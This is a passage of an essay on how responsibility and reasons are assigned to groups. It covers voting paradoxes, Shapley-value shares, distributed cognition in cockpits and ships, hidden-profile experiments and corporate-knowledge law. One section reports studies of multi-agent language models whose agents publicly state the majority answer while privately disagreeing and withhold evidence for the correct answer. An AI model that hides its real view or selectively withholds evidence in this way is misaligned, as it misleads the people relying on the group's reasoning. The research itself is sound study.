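Jiang and Naumov also measure how hard it is to check whether a procedure never leaves a void at a given order. For the first order, the checker must determine whether, for every course of action that leads to harm, there is a participant who could have prevented the harm for every later choice by the others. That question has three layers of "for every" and "there is", and each further order adds two more. The problem for order *d* is Π<sub>2d+1</sub>-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question with that many layers. An inquirer therefore can't expect a method that works quickly for every large procedure. She can check a panel of five by hand, because five yes-or-no votes combine in only 32 ways, but thirty votes combine in more than a billion. An investigator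 of a single past decision has less to check, though she still has to work out what later participants could have done.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

The tests so far establish whether someone is responsible, but not how much. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) combines the NESS test with probabilities to calculate shares of responsibility. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Braking would have left the first car with a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second with a 0.6 chance.

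If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib treat that much as unavoidable and divide the remaining 0.88. They use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that adds the participants' actual choices one at a time and averages each participant's effect over every possible order:

- Adding the first car's choice first raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. The second car's choice then raises it from 0.6 to 1, an increase of 0.4.
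- Adding the second car's choice first raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.2, an increase of 0.08. The first car's choice then adds 0.8.

The first car's share is the average of 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. The second car's is the average of 0.08 and 0.4, which is 0.24. The first car gets the larger share because its brakes would probably have worked.

The same formula gives each member of the unanimous panel a fifth of the responsibility, but gives each member of the majority in a 3 to 2 vote a third. A member's share therefore shrinks as more colleagues vote with her. That may suit a court dividing the cost of compensation. It is harder to accept as a measure of blame, and *Who is responsible* argues instead that everyone who knowingly takes part in a killing is fully responsible for it, however many others join in. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalized moral responsibility.

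To use their formula, an inquirer needs a complete list of the participants, every action open to each of them at each stage, the probability of every result, and the strategy each participant followed, including how likely they were to act otherwise. The engineers of a braking system may have measured some of these. The benefits office has a log of one sequence of events. It shows that an officer passed over the carers' box, but not how often she did so or how likely her colleagues were to catch the mistake. Even the simpler tests require some of this information, since a count of votes does not include a member's alternatives and expectations. In *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, the philosopher van Hees assumes that certain people are responsible but that an inquirer cannot easily identify them, because she lacks information and evidence is expensive to gather. He aims to design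 procedures that lead the participants themselves to reveal who is responsible.

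## Group conclusions that no member holds

An organization can have a clear rationale for a decision even if none of the people who made the decision accepts that rationale. This can happen when several people vote separately on each point the decision depends on.

The benefits office decides whether each condition holds by a majority of its three officers. Suppose officer A thinks the partner has moved out, officer B thinks he earns less than the limit, and officer C thinks the exemption for carers applies. Each officer therefore thinks that one condition fails and the other two hold.

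| | Partner lives in the home? | Earns more than the limit? | No exemption applies? | What the officer would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | no | yes | yes | continue payment |
| Officer B | yes | no | yes | continue payment |
| Officer C | yes | yes | no | continue payment |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | continue, 3 to 0 |

All three findings pass, so the office stops the payment. If the officers had voted directly on the payment, all of them would have voted to continue it. The three findings are the office's rationale because together they support the stop and the office acted on them, but no officer believes all three. The manager who signs the order might come to believe them by trusting the sheet, but the result doesn't depend on that, since a spreadsheet that counted the votes and applied the rule would also stop the payment.

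Three officers can vote in 64 ways that make all three findings pass. In 42 of these, at least two officers would continue the payment, and in six of the 42 all three would. These counts are not probabilities, because officers who read the same file will usually agree about most of it.

The causes of the decision in the table are easy to identify. Each finding passed by one vote, so either officer who voted for it could have reversed it and kept the payment going. All three officers were therefore pivotal, and they also pass the NESS test. An inquirer can name all three as people who stopped the payment, but can't name anyone who held the reason for stopping it. On the appeals panel that voted 5 to 0, nobody was pivotal, but all five members may have accepted every finding.

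### The doctrinal paradox

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, law professors at New York University, studied this pattern in courts where several judges sit together. Their paper *Unpacking the Court* (1986) distinguishes preferences from judgments. If one person prefers meat and another fish, neither is wrong. But if one judge thinks two parties had a contract and another thinks they didn't, at least one of the judges is wrong, and both have reason to think again. Kornhauser and Sager regard deciding cases as combining judgments.

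A standard example is a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, a second accepts only that there was a contract, and a third accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken such a contract. If the court votes on each point, both pass 2 to 1 and the defendant is liable. If it votes directly on liability, the defendant wins 2 to 1. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox.

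In the contract case, the first judge does hold the court's whole rationale. When there are only two points, at least one member always will, because any two majorities of the same group share a member. With three points, as in the benefits office, the majorities may have no member in common.

The paradox also occurs when either of two grounds is enough to support a conclusion. Suppose a court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges would order a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

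In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) propose that judges who face the paradox should discuss which way of voting suits the case and then take a "metavote" on it. They would consider, for instance, whether the outcome or the rationale matters more and how serious the consequences are. At the benefits office, whoever wrote the rule of following the majority on each finding made this choice in advance, and so also contributed to the stopped payment.

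### The discursive dilemma

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that the problem can arise in any group that decides one matter on the basis of others, not only in courts. He describes three worker-owners who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safeguard against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious, the safeguard works and they can bear the loss. Their votes follow the same pattern as the officers' votes, so a majority accepts each condition although all three workers reject giving up the pay rise.

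The connected decisions may also be months apart. In March a political party votes not to raise taxes, and in June it votes to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to spend more on everything else. Suppose it has three members:

- The first wants no tax rise, more defence spending and cuts elsewhere.
- The second wants no tax rise, less defence spending and more spending elsewhere.
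- The third wants higher taxes and more spending on both.

Each member's views are consistent, but if the party decides each question by majority vote, it will promise more spending on everything with no tax rise, a programme that no member supports. It can avoid this by letting the March and June votes settle the matter, but then it must cut other spending against the wishes of two of its three members. Someone who asked in September why the party had chosen cuts would have to look at the earlier votes, and the people who cast them may since have left.

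Pettit calls this choice the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its own views consistent and sometimes overrule its members. A group that chooses consistency can also keep the majority's conclusion and give up a premise. The benefits office could continue the payment this way, but it would have to decide which finding to drop, and all three passed by the same margin.

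### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that many procedures besides majority voting have this problem. Suppose two or more people each judge whether P is true, whether Q is true, and whether P and Q are both true. Each person's judgments are complete (for every claim, the person accepts either it or its denial), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts any of the claims that follow from those already accepted). List and Pettit set three conditions for a procedure that turns these judgments into the group's judgments:

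- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of such judgments that the members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The theorem is that no procedure meets all three conditions and always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

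The proof for three people supposes that the first accepts both P and Q, the second only P, and the third only Q. P, Q, and the denial of "both P and Q" then have two supporters each, so by anonymity and systematicity the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both P and Q", which implies P, a claim it has rejected. List and Pettit extend the proof to larger odd numbers by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both claims and one who rejects both. For even numbers, they construct a tie between "both P and Q" and its denial, so the group must accept both or neither.

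In practice, a group avoids the problem by giving up at least one requirement. It can drop universal domain by having its members talk until their views are close enough for majority voting to work. It can drop anonymity by adopting one person's judgments, and an inquirer then knows who holds the rationale. The benefits office drops systematicity, because its officers vote only on the findings and derive the conclusion from those votes. A group can also drop completeness, for example by adopting only what everyone accepts. Under that rule, the three officers would agree to continue the payment but would make no finding on any of the three conditions, because they are not unanimous on any of them.

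The theorem does not show that groups must be irrational, because it assumes systematicity, which List and Pettit concede is a demanding condition. An office has an obvious reason to treat its findings differently from the order that depends on them. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2009) reports that theorists have since worked out which sets of claims allow a procedure to meet similar conditions, including that no single member dictates the result.

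### What an inquirer can recover

In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on each consideration and derives the decision from the results. This leaves a record of the rationale, which the mother can dispute point by point. But if the office publishes only the majority's view on each finding, and not the individual votes, she won't learn that every officer who read her file would have kept paying her.

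Under a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the decision. The record would show a 3 to 0 vote to continue the payment, and an auditor who asked why would get three answers. Officer A would say that no partner lives there, B that the partner earns too little, and C that the mother is a carer. Each officer would reject the other two answers. The office could accurately tell the auditor only that at least one condition fails. If the partner later got a large pay rise, the office could not tell from that answer whether to review the case.

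This loss is harmless for some decisions. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro's is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but votes for the bistro because it is round the corner. If the friends voted first on whether to choose by food alone and then on which food is better, they would choose the ribs. Kornhauser and Sager think the friends should go to the bistro, since two of them want to. The friends are combining preferences and owe each other no reasons, whereas the officers are judging whether a family meets conditions set by rules, so the family has a claim to know which condition it met or failed.

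### Does the office have reasons of its own?

Pettit uses the discursive dilemma to argue that some groups have minds of their own. In outline, his argument is:

1. People who pursue a purpose together must accept, as a group, judgments about how to act.
2. They usually reach these judgments by discussion, so the group builds up a record of them.
3. The judgments on record limit which new ones would be consistent, so the group will face the discursive dilemma.
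4. A group that lets its judgments conflict can neither pursue its purpose effectively nor keep the respect of members and outsiders. It must therefore keep them consistent, even if it sometimes has to overrule its members.
5. Something that forms judgments and intentions, revises them rationally and acts on them is an intentional subject, meaning that it really has those judgments and intentions.
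6. A group that keeps its judgments consistent does all this, and its judgments can differ from those of every member.

He concludes that such a group is an intentional subject distinct from its members. He also considers it a kind of person, because others can hold it to what it has declared, although he calls such persons "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic".

The fourth step is partly a claim about how organizations behave. Pettit allows that a group may sometimes tolerate an inconsistency, but not as a general practice. This is plausible for a party that has to face voters but less clear for a large public body, where one branch may treat the mother as living with a partner while another treats her as living alone, and nobody compares the files.

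The philosopher Anthony Quinton rejected the conclusion. In a passage Pettit quotes, he says that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphorical, indirect way of talking about what all or most members believe. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin similarly thought we describe groups as subjects only "by figment". The philosopher Angelo Corlett applies the idea to blame. According to Giubilini and Levy's *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* (2018), he thinks the claim that Exxon is responsible for an oil spill can be restated as a claim about certain directors and senior managers.

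The table is a counterexample to Quinton's version. "The office found that all three conditions hold" cannot mean that most officers believe this, since none does. But a sceptic can drop the summary of beliefs and say that two officers voted for each finding and the office had a rule for combining the votes. On this view, only the votes and the rule are real, and "the office's reason" is a short name for what they produce. Pettit accepts that copying the members' judgments and their readiness to follow the procedure would also copy all the group's judgments, but he argues that the group is still distinct because its judgments can conflict with those of its members. Whether that is enough depends on the fifth step. A sceptic who thinks that a mind takes more than organized behaviour will reject that step, and we cannot settle that disagreement by looking at the votes in the table.

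Kornhauser and Sager object that Pettit treats groups too much like people. An ideally rational person could make her reasons and conclusions consistent, but in a paradoxical case a group cannot follow the majority on both its reasons and its outcome. Pettit favours following the majority on the reasons. Kornhauser and Sager argue that he must defend that choice separately, since comparing a group to a person does not justify it.

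The mother can appeal without resolving this dispute. Pettit and the sceptic would find the same three considerations on the sheet. They would disagree about whether the office itself believed those considerations, and so perhaps about whether it deserves blame if they were false.

### Legislatures

Courts often ask what a legislature intended by a statute. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle objected that Congress is a "they", not an "it". *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, a New Rambler review of a book by the legal scholar Richard Ekins, sets out the argument that a legislature's single intent is a fiction, because each legislator has their own intent and there is no clear way to combine them.

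Suppose a legislature passed the rule that stops the allowance when a partner lives in the home. Some members wanted to save money, some thought couples should share their income, and others traded their votes for support on another bill. None of these groups was a majority. A court must now decide whether a former partner who rents the spare room counts as a partner. The members' motives support different answers, and most members never thought about lodgers.

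Textualists hold that judges should ask how a reasonable person would read the words of a statute. They start from the view that in hard cases interpreters can't expect to discover what Congress actually decided about the point in dispute. Manning (2015) observes that most of their rivals start from the same view, including legal realists, pragmatists and followers of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

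Ekins replies that adding up the members' intents is the wrong approach, and he defends the legislature as a group that can have intentions. The example of the benefits office partly supports him, since the office's rationale is not the sum of its officers' beliefs either. Having many members therefore does not show that a body has no rationale. But the officers voted on each finding, while legislators usually take their final vote on a whole bill, which is a conclusion-based procedure. Even if the bill opens with a list of its purposes, a member can vote for it while rejecting one of them. Shepsle's doubt therefore applies more strongly to a legislature's reasons for passing a bill than to the text, which a majority did adopt.

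## Knowledge and reasons spread across a system

The three officers at the benefits office all read the same file and disagreed about it. But in many organizations, each person sees only part of the evidence, and forms, instruments and routines help combine it. Distributed cognition is the view that people and tools can remember, calculate and decide together, without any one of them doing the whole task. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, developed this view by watching crews at work on ships and in aircraft.

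### Fixing a ship's position

In November 1980 Hutchins went aboard a US Navy ship to study the crew who ran its steam engines. As Hutchins (1995) recounts in *Cognition in the Wild*, he then spent most of a day on the navigation bridge while the ship came in from the Pacific to Seattle. On a long passage one person usually navigates alone. Near a port, according to Hutchins, the calculations may be more than any individual can manage, and a team takes over. The team finds the ship's position, or "fix", every few minutes:

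1. The plotter, who works at the chart, chooses three landmarks. A recorder passes their names by phone to two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship.
2. When the recorder gives the signal, the bearing takers sight the landmarks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale, and read off the directions.
3. The recorder hears the bearings over the phone and writes them in a log with the time.
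4. The plotter sets each bearing on a one-armed protractor, known as a hoey, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. If a tower is due east of the ship, for example, the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs west from the tower.
5. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, which gives the ship's position. Another crew member reports the depth of the water, and the plotter compares it with the depth printed on the chart.
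6. The plotter works out where the ship will be at the next fix and chooses landmarks for it.

The third line is there to expose errors. Two lines that aren't parallel always cross at a point, even if one of the bearings is wrong, but a wrong third bearing usually makes the triangle large.

The plotter ends up knowing where the ship is, but nobody has all the evidence for that position. A bearing taker knows the direction of a tower but not where the ship is, and the plotter has not seen the tower. If the bearing taker sighted the wrong tower, the log will record the bearing correctly, but the bearing will be useless for finding the ship's position. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of one of Hutchins's articles, notes that he considers overlapping knowledge in the team important. A plotter who used to take bearings can guess which tower a colleague has confused with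 another. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on a mariners' forum, a sailor who served from 1972 to 1987 confirms the account and adds that a separate team plotted the position by radar at the same time.

### How a cockpit "remembers" landing speeds

An airliner's wings are designed for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps, and each setting has a lowest safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. The wings may stop producing enough lift if the crew slow down too much before extending the panels, but extending them too early puts a heavy air load on them.

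Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, describes the procedure on the MD-80, a mid-sized jet. About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and finds the card for that weight in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a lowest safe speed of 227 knots with all the panels in and 177 knots with the slats out, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot props up the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then marks the speeds on their own airspeed dial by sliding small markers, called speed bugs, around its edge.

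As the aircraft slows and the needle approaches a marker, the flying pilot calls out the name of the next wing setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves a lever to the label with that name. On the final approach, an orange marker shows the target speed. At 500 feet, the pilot who is not flying calls out something like "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning the aircraft is four knots fast and descending at 700 feet a minute. The base of the orange marker happens to be about ten knots wide, so a pilot can tell that the speed is within five knots of the target if the needle points at any part of the marker. The engineers never planned this use.

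Once the markers are in place, neither pilot has to remember the numbers 227 or 128, though both must remember what each marker means. They also don't need to know how safe speed varies with weight, because the booklet contains those figures. The pilots may remember the speeds too, but the procedure doesn't depend on it. Hutchins therefore calls the markers "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds", rejecting the usual description of them as memory aids.

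The reason for the landing speed is also divided among people. Either pilot could explain that an aircraft should land slowly enough to stop on the runway but fast enough to climb away if the landing fails. But somebody else worked out long before the flight that 128 knots meets both demands at 122,000 pounds.

### Three claims about such systems

Hutchins's cases can be used to support three claims, which need different evidence:

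- Scattered information: different people and documents hold different facts that bear on the outcome.
- Joint computation: people and tools together work out the outcome, in steps that no one of them carries out alone.
- Reasons of the system's own: the system itself takes some considerations to favour what it does.

To show that information was scattered, an inquirer has to find out what each person knew at the time and what each document contained. These findings alone do not show that anything combined the information. In the case of the wrong man's wage, nobody put together what the payroll clerk and the officers separately knew.

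Evidence for joint computation has to show how one part affected the next. Hutchins does this by tracing a speed from the card, through the spoken words, to the marker on the dial and then to the lever. We can also consider how changing one part would affect the others. If the pilot opens the booklet at the wrong page, both dials will show the wrong speeds, even if both pilots read the card correctly and set their markers to match.

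Showing that an organization has reasons requires more than showing that its parts compute something together. If Pettit is right about group agents, we would look for signs that the organization gives up a conclusion when it learns that a premise was false. In a cockpit, a speed marker set at 128 knots stays there until a pilot moves it, even after someone finds an error in the weight used to calculate the speed. Hutchins argues in his cockpit study for joint computation and does not try to show that the cockpit has reasons.

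An inquirer who wants to know why an organization made a decision needs evidence of where the relevant information was held and how the parts of the system processed it together. She can then find the facts held there and work out which of them the decision rested on. She needs the claim that the system has reasons of its own only if she also wants to blame the organization separately from its staff.

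### Groups that fail to pool what they know

In Hutchins's cases, a tested routine brings the scattered information together. Groups that rely on ordinary discussion often fail to combine it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. In some groups, every member read all the facts about the candidates. In others, each member read a sheet that left out different facts. The group's sheets together contained all the facts, but most members' own sheets made the best candidate look worse than a rival.

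Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Suppose candidate A has eight good points and candidate B has four. Each member reads all four of B's good points but only two of A's, with a different two for each member. Everyone then prefers B by four points to two, although together they know enough to prefer A by eight to four.

When every member had read everything, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, compared with 18% when the facts were divided among members. Most groups with divided facts picked whichever candidate had the most support before they began talking. Memory tests before and after the discussion showed that it tended to preserve members' distorted pictures of the candidates.

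Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups talked far more about facts that everyone knew than about facts only one member knew, and groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Practice does not remove the bias, since Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, found that teams of three physicians also mentioned shared facts about a patient more often and earlier than unshared ones. In an experiment on choosing a professor for a teaching award, Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the amount of unshared information a group discussed affected the quality of its decision, but the amount of shared information did not.

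*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, lists several explanations for why groups overlook facts that only some members know: the tendency to talk about common facts, the difficulty of remembering a lot of information, and a bias towards recalling facts that support one's first preference. A member who forgets the one fact that counts against her preferred option has not concealed it, but it will still be missing from the minutes.

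### The same test for groups of language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of AI agents. In one task, four agents must choose whether to evacuate a village to West City over a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, or North Hill by road. They share seven facts, and each has one fact of its own. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. No agent starts with enough facts to rule out either route, so the agents must combine what they know to establish that North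 Hill is the right answer.

Li and colleagues also gave three tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted online for 15 minutes. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) later ran HiddenBench on other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives the share of correct answers, which Li and colleagues counted by member and Babu and colleagues counted by group.

| | Facts divided, before discussion | Facts divided, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
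|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 tasks | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% |

Discussion closed slightly more than half of the performance gap between divided and full information for people, but less than a third of it for GPT-4.1. This compares a few human groups with one model, so it does not show that AI agents in general are worse at pooling facts. The best of the 15 models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1% after discussion, and larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

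Li and colleagues tested whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them by making each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. The instructions limited each agent to one or two sentences per turn, which may have discouraged disclosure, but over 15 rounds an agent had time to state all eight of its facts. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents worked out sensible ways to communicate but often failed to compute a correct joint answer from data divided among them. Sharing may therefore be enough when the answer follows easily from the facts, but not when it takes a long calculation.

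Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical model of when discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority. It uses three rates. When an agent disagrees with the majority it sees, it states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*. If it does so, it adopts that answer as its own with probability *a*. The third rate, γ, is the net rate at which agents who speak their minds and meet dissent move to the correct answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, the few correct agents gain ground only if voiced dissent corrects more agents than conformity converts:

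(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < γ / (γ + *a*)

With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.1, so the group can recover if dissenters hide their view less than about 55% of the time. If agents adopt what they say nine times out of ten (*a* = 0.9), the threshold falls to 40%.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing each agent's public statement with its answer to a separate query it was told nobody else would see. They do not assume that the private answer is what the agent really believes. As their model predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above the threshold. This pattern appeared on HiddenBench and two other sets of tasks but was unclear on a fourth. Models that reason at length before answering tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence for the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more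 of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, but made poorer use of what the group shared.

These results bear on what an inquirer can learn from a record of the discussion. If four agents agree on East Town and cite its shelter and volunteers, those are probably the considerations the group acted on. But one agent had been told about the fire in its instructions. An inquirer who reads only the messages will learn the group's rationale, but not that one member had a fact that would have helped to defeat it.

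### Knowing who knows

The social psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed in the 1980s that people who live or work together develop a transactive memory, in which each member remembers some things and who knows the rest. One partner in a couple may know nothing about the car insurance except that the other deals with it, and that is usually enough. In a 1991 experiment by Wegner and two colleagues, couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when they could divide the material as they liked. When the experimenters told each person what to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, apparently because the imposed division conflicted with the one they already had.

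Transactive memory may help with hidden profiles. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when the critical clues were divided. The result fits Wegner's idea but doesn't prove it, since people who know each other may also find it easier to disagree.

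When a member leaves, the group loses what she knew and may also lose track of the fact that anyone knew it. Suppose the officers in the benefits office always ask one payroll clerk when a wage looks odd, because she remembers which employees share a name. If she retires, her successor can search the same database, but a new officer won't know to ask about shared names. A later inquirer has the same difficulty, because nothing in the family's file points to the clerk's notes, even if they are in the archive. An airline loses much less when one pilot replaces another, because the cards, markers and standard training give the next crew most of what it needs.

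The agents in HiddenBench began with no transactive memory, since nobody told them that their facts differed. When Li and colleagues did tell them, 36.7% of GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly, and an instruction to share everything raised this to 46.7%. Babu and colleagues instead added a controller that decides after each message whether to ask for new evidence, challenge the leading answer or bring in another agent. To get new evidence, it calls on the agent that has spoken least, which probably has the most left to share. Groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents answered every test task correctly under the simplest version of the controller. The method takes a lot of computation, because it tries out alternative messages before adopting one, but it shows that a group can make up for not knowing who knows what by asking systematically.

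### Is a marker part of remembering?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to a common argument that thinking extends beyond the head. The argument infers that an object is part of a person's thinking because the two are coupled, meaning that each affects the other. Adams and Aizawa call this inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. A mathematician and her pencil affect each other as she does a sum, but it does not follow that any of the mathematics happens in the pencil. Similarly, a pilot may rely on a marker without the marker being part of any remembering. Adams and Aizawa add that genuine thought involves representations that don't get their meaning from somebody else's conventions. A marker at 128 knots stands for the landing speed only because pilots use it that way.

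The philosopher Andy Clark has replied that nobody claims the pencil thinks. A single brain cell doesn't think either, and the question is whether the whole it belongs to does. Hutchins also has a reply, because he does not argue from coupling alone. He calls the cockpit's process a memory because the crew create a representation, keep it, and later use it to organize what they do. His *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* argues that cognitive science made a category error of its own by taking abilities that people have when they work with others and with tools, and crediting them to what is inside the person.

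The cockpit has a memory in Hutchins's sense of the word. Adams and Aizawa can reply that this sense is useful but describes a different kind of thing from human memory, and Hutchins himself points out one difference, that a pilot is much more likely to forget a value than a marker is to lose it. An accident investigator needs to know where the marker was, who put it there and what the crew did because of it. Both sides can accept the same answers to those questions, so the investigation doesn't depend on which side is right. The objection matters more to the claim that a system has reasons of its own. If the sheet in the benefits office has meaning only because officers and managers read it in a certain way, a sceptic can say that any reasons belong to those people rather than to the system.

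### "The system decided"

A further worry is that, in practice, each official may escape blame by saying that the system stopped the payment. This would be the collective model that Thompson rejects, with tools counted as members alongside people.

A careful description of a system can make it easier to hold individuals responsible. Suppose an MD-80 approaches at the wrong speed because the crew used the wrong card. Hutchins's account identifies the pilot who chose the card, the display a few inches above it that showed the true weight, and the point at which each pilot had to confirm aloud that the markers were correct. An investigator can apply Thompson's tests to each of these acts. Blaming the system excuses the pilots only if the inquiry never describes these steps. Having so many checks still carries a risk, because each pilot may relax, believing the other will notice a mistake.

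Hidden profiles are harder cases because a member who kept quiet about the decisive fact helped to cause the bad decision, but usually didn't know that the others lacked it, so her ignorance will often excuse her. The person who arranged the discussion may have a weaker excuse. Li and colleagues tried a simple procedure in which each agent states one or two relevant facts and one reason to doubt the leading answer, for two rounds, before anyone votes. GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80%. Someone who knows that groups tend to overlook unshared facts and has the authority to impose such a procedure, but doesn't, may be negligent even though she never had any of the facts.

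## How the law finds a company's knowledge and intent

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. Sending a false invoice, for example, is usually fraud only if the sender knew it was false or did not care. Philosophers disagree about whether an organization has a mind of its own, but a court trying a company still has to reach a verdict, so it needs a further rule to decide whose knowledge and intent count as the company's.

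English courts have traditionally looked for one senior person with the guilty state of mind. Federal courts in the United States look for it in any employee acting within the scope of the job. Prosecutors there must also show that the employee meant to benefit the company, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Both approaches are hard to apply when several people each knew part of what mattered. Some courts have therefore added together what employees knew, and some legislatures and scholars would infer a company's intent from its culture or systems.

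### The directing mind

In *Lennard's Carrying Co. v. Asiatic Petroleum* (1915), a ship with defective boilers ran aground and its cargo burned. By statute, a shipowner did not have to pay for a fire that happened without his "actual fault or privity", meaning his personal fault or knowledge. The owner was a company, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the fault of Mr Lennard, who managed the ship, was the company's own fault because he was its directing mind. A company's directing mind is the senior person or people whose knowledge and intent the law treats as the company's own.

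In a 1956 case, Lord Justice Denning compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as its brain and other staff as "nothing more than hands to do the work". The company's directors met only once a year, so the court relied on the intention of the managers who ran the business.

The leading criminal case is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a Tesco store in Northwich had a poster in its window offering Radiant washing powder for a shilling less than usual. One evening the specially marked packets ran out, and an assistant, Miss Rogers, put out ordinary ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. He was supposed to check the special offers, but he wrote "All special offers O.K." in the record book without looking at the soap shelf. The next day a pensioner had to pay the full price and complained.

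The local inspector prosecuted Tesco for charging more than it had advertised. Tesco had a defence under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968 if the offence was the fault of "another person" and Tesco itself had taken all reasonable precautions. Both sides agreed on what Rogers and Clement had done but disputed whether Clement's carelessness counted as Tesco's own.

The prosecution argued that "the brain of a company is spread over many persons" and that Clement, who had a staff of about 60, was part of it. Lord Reid disagreed. In his view, a person whose mind counts as the company's acts *as* the company, not *for* it. Normally only the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers do this, along with anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of the business. Clement carried out orders passed down through a regional director, an area controller and a branch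 inspector, so he was "another person". Tesco had done enough by training and inspecting its managers carefully, and the Lords allowed its appeal.

The prosecution had warned that this would mean "one law for the rich and another for the poor". It asked the court to imagine three similar supermarkets, one run by its individual owner, one by the managing director of a small company, and one by a Tesco manager. If the same mistake happened in each, only Tesco would escape. Lord Reid's reasoning suggests a reply. He thought Parliament created such defences to separate people who are to blame from those who are not, and an owner who neglects his own shelves is to blame, whereas Tesco's directors had done nothing wrong. This is a good answer for one mistake in one shop, but it is weaker as a general defence of the rule, because the more layers a company puts between its directors and its work,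 the less likely any director is to know of or take part in an offence.

Six weeks after the judgment, a minister told Parliament that the decision had not significantly weakened the Act (Hansard, 1971). The MP who had asked about it objected that nobody had expected a large business to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers".

### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

The rule had more serious consequences after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized on 6 March 1987, killing 193 people. The ship had flooded after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who was supposed to check that they were closed had left for the bridge, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers ashore had turned down captains' requests for a warning light on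 the bridge. The public inquiry concluded that the "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

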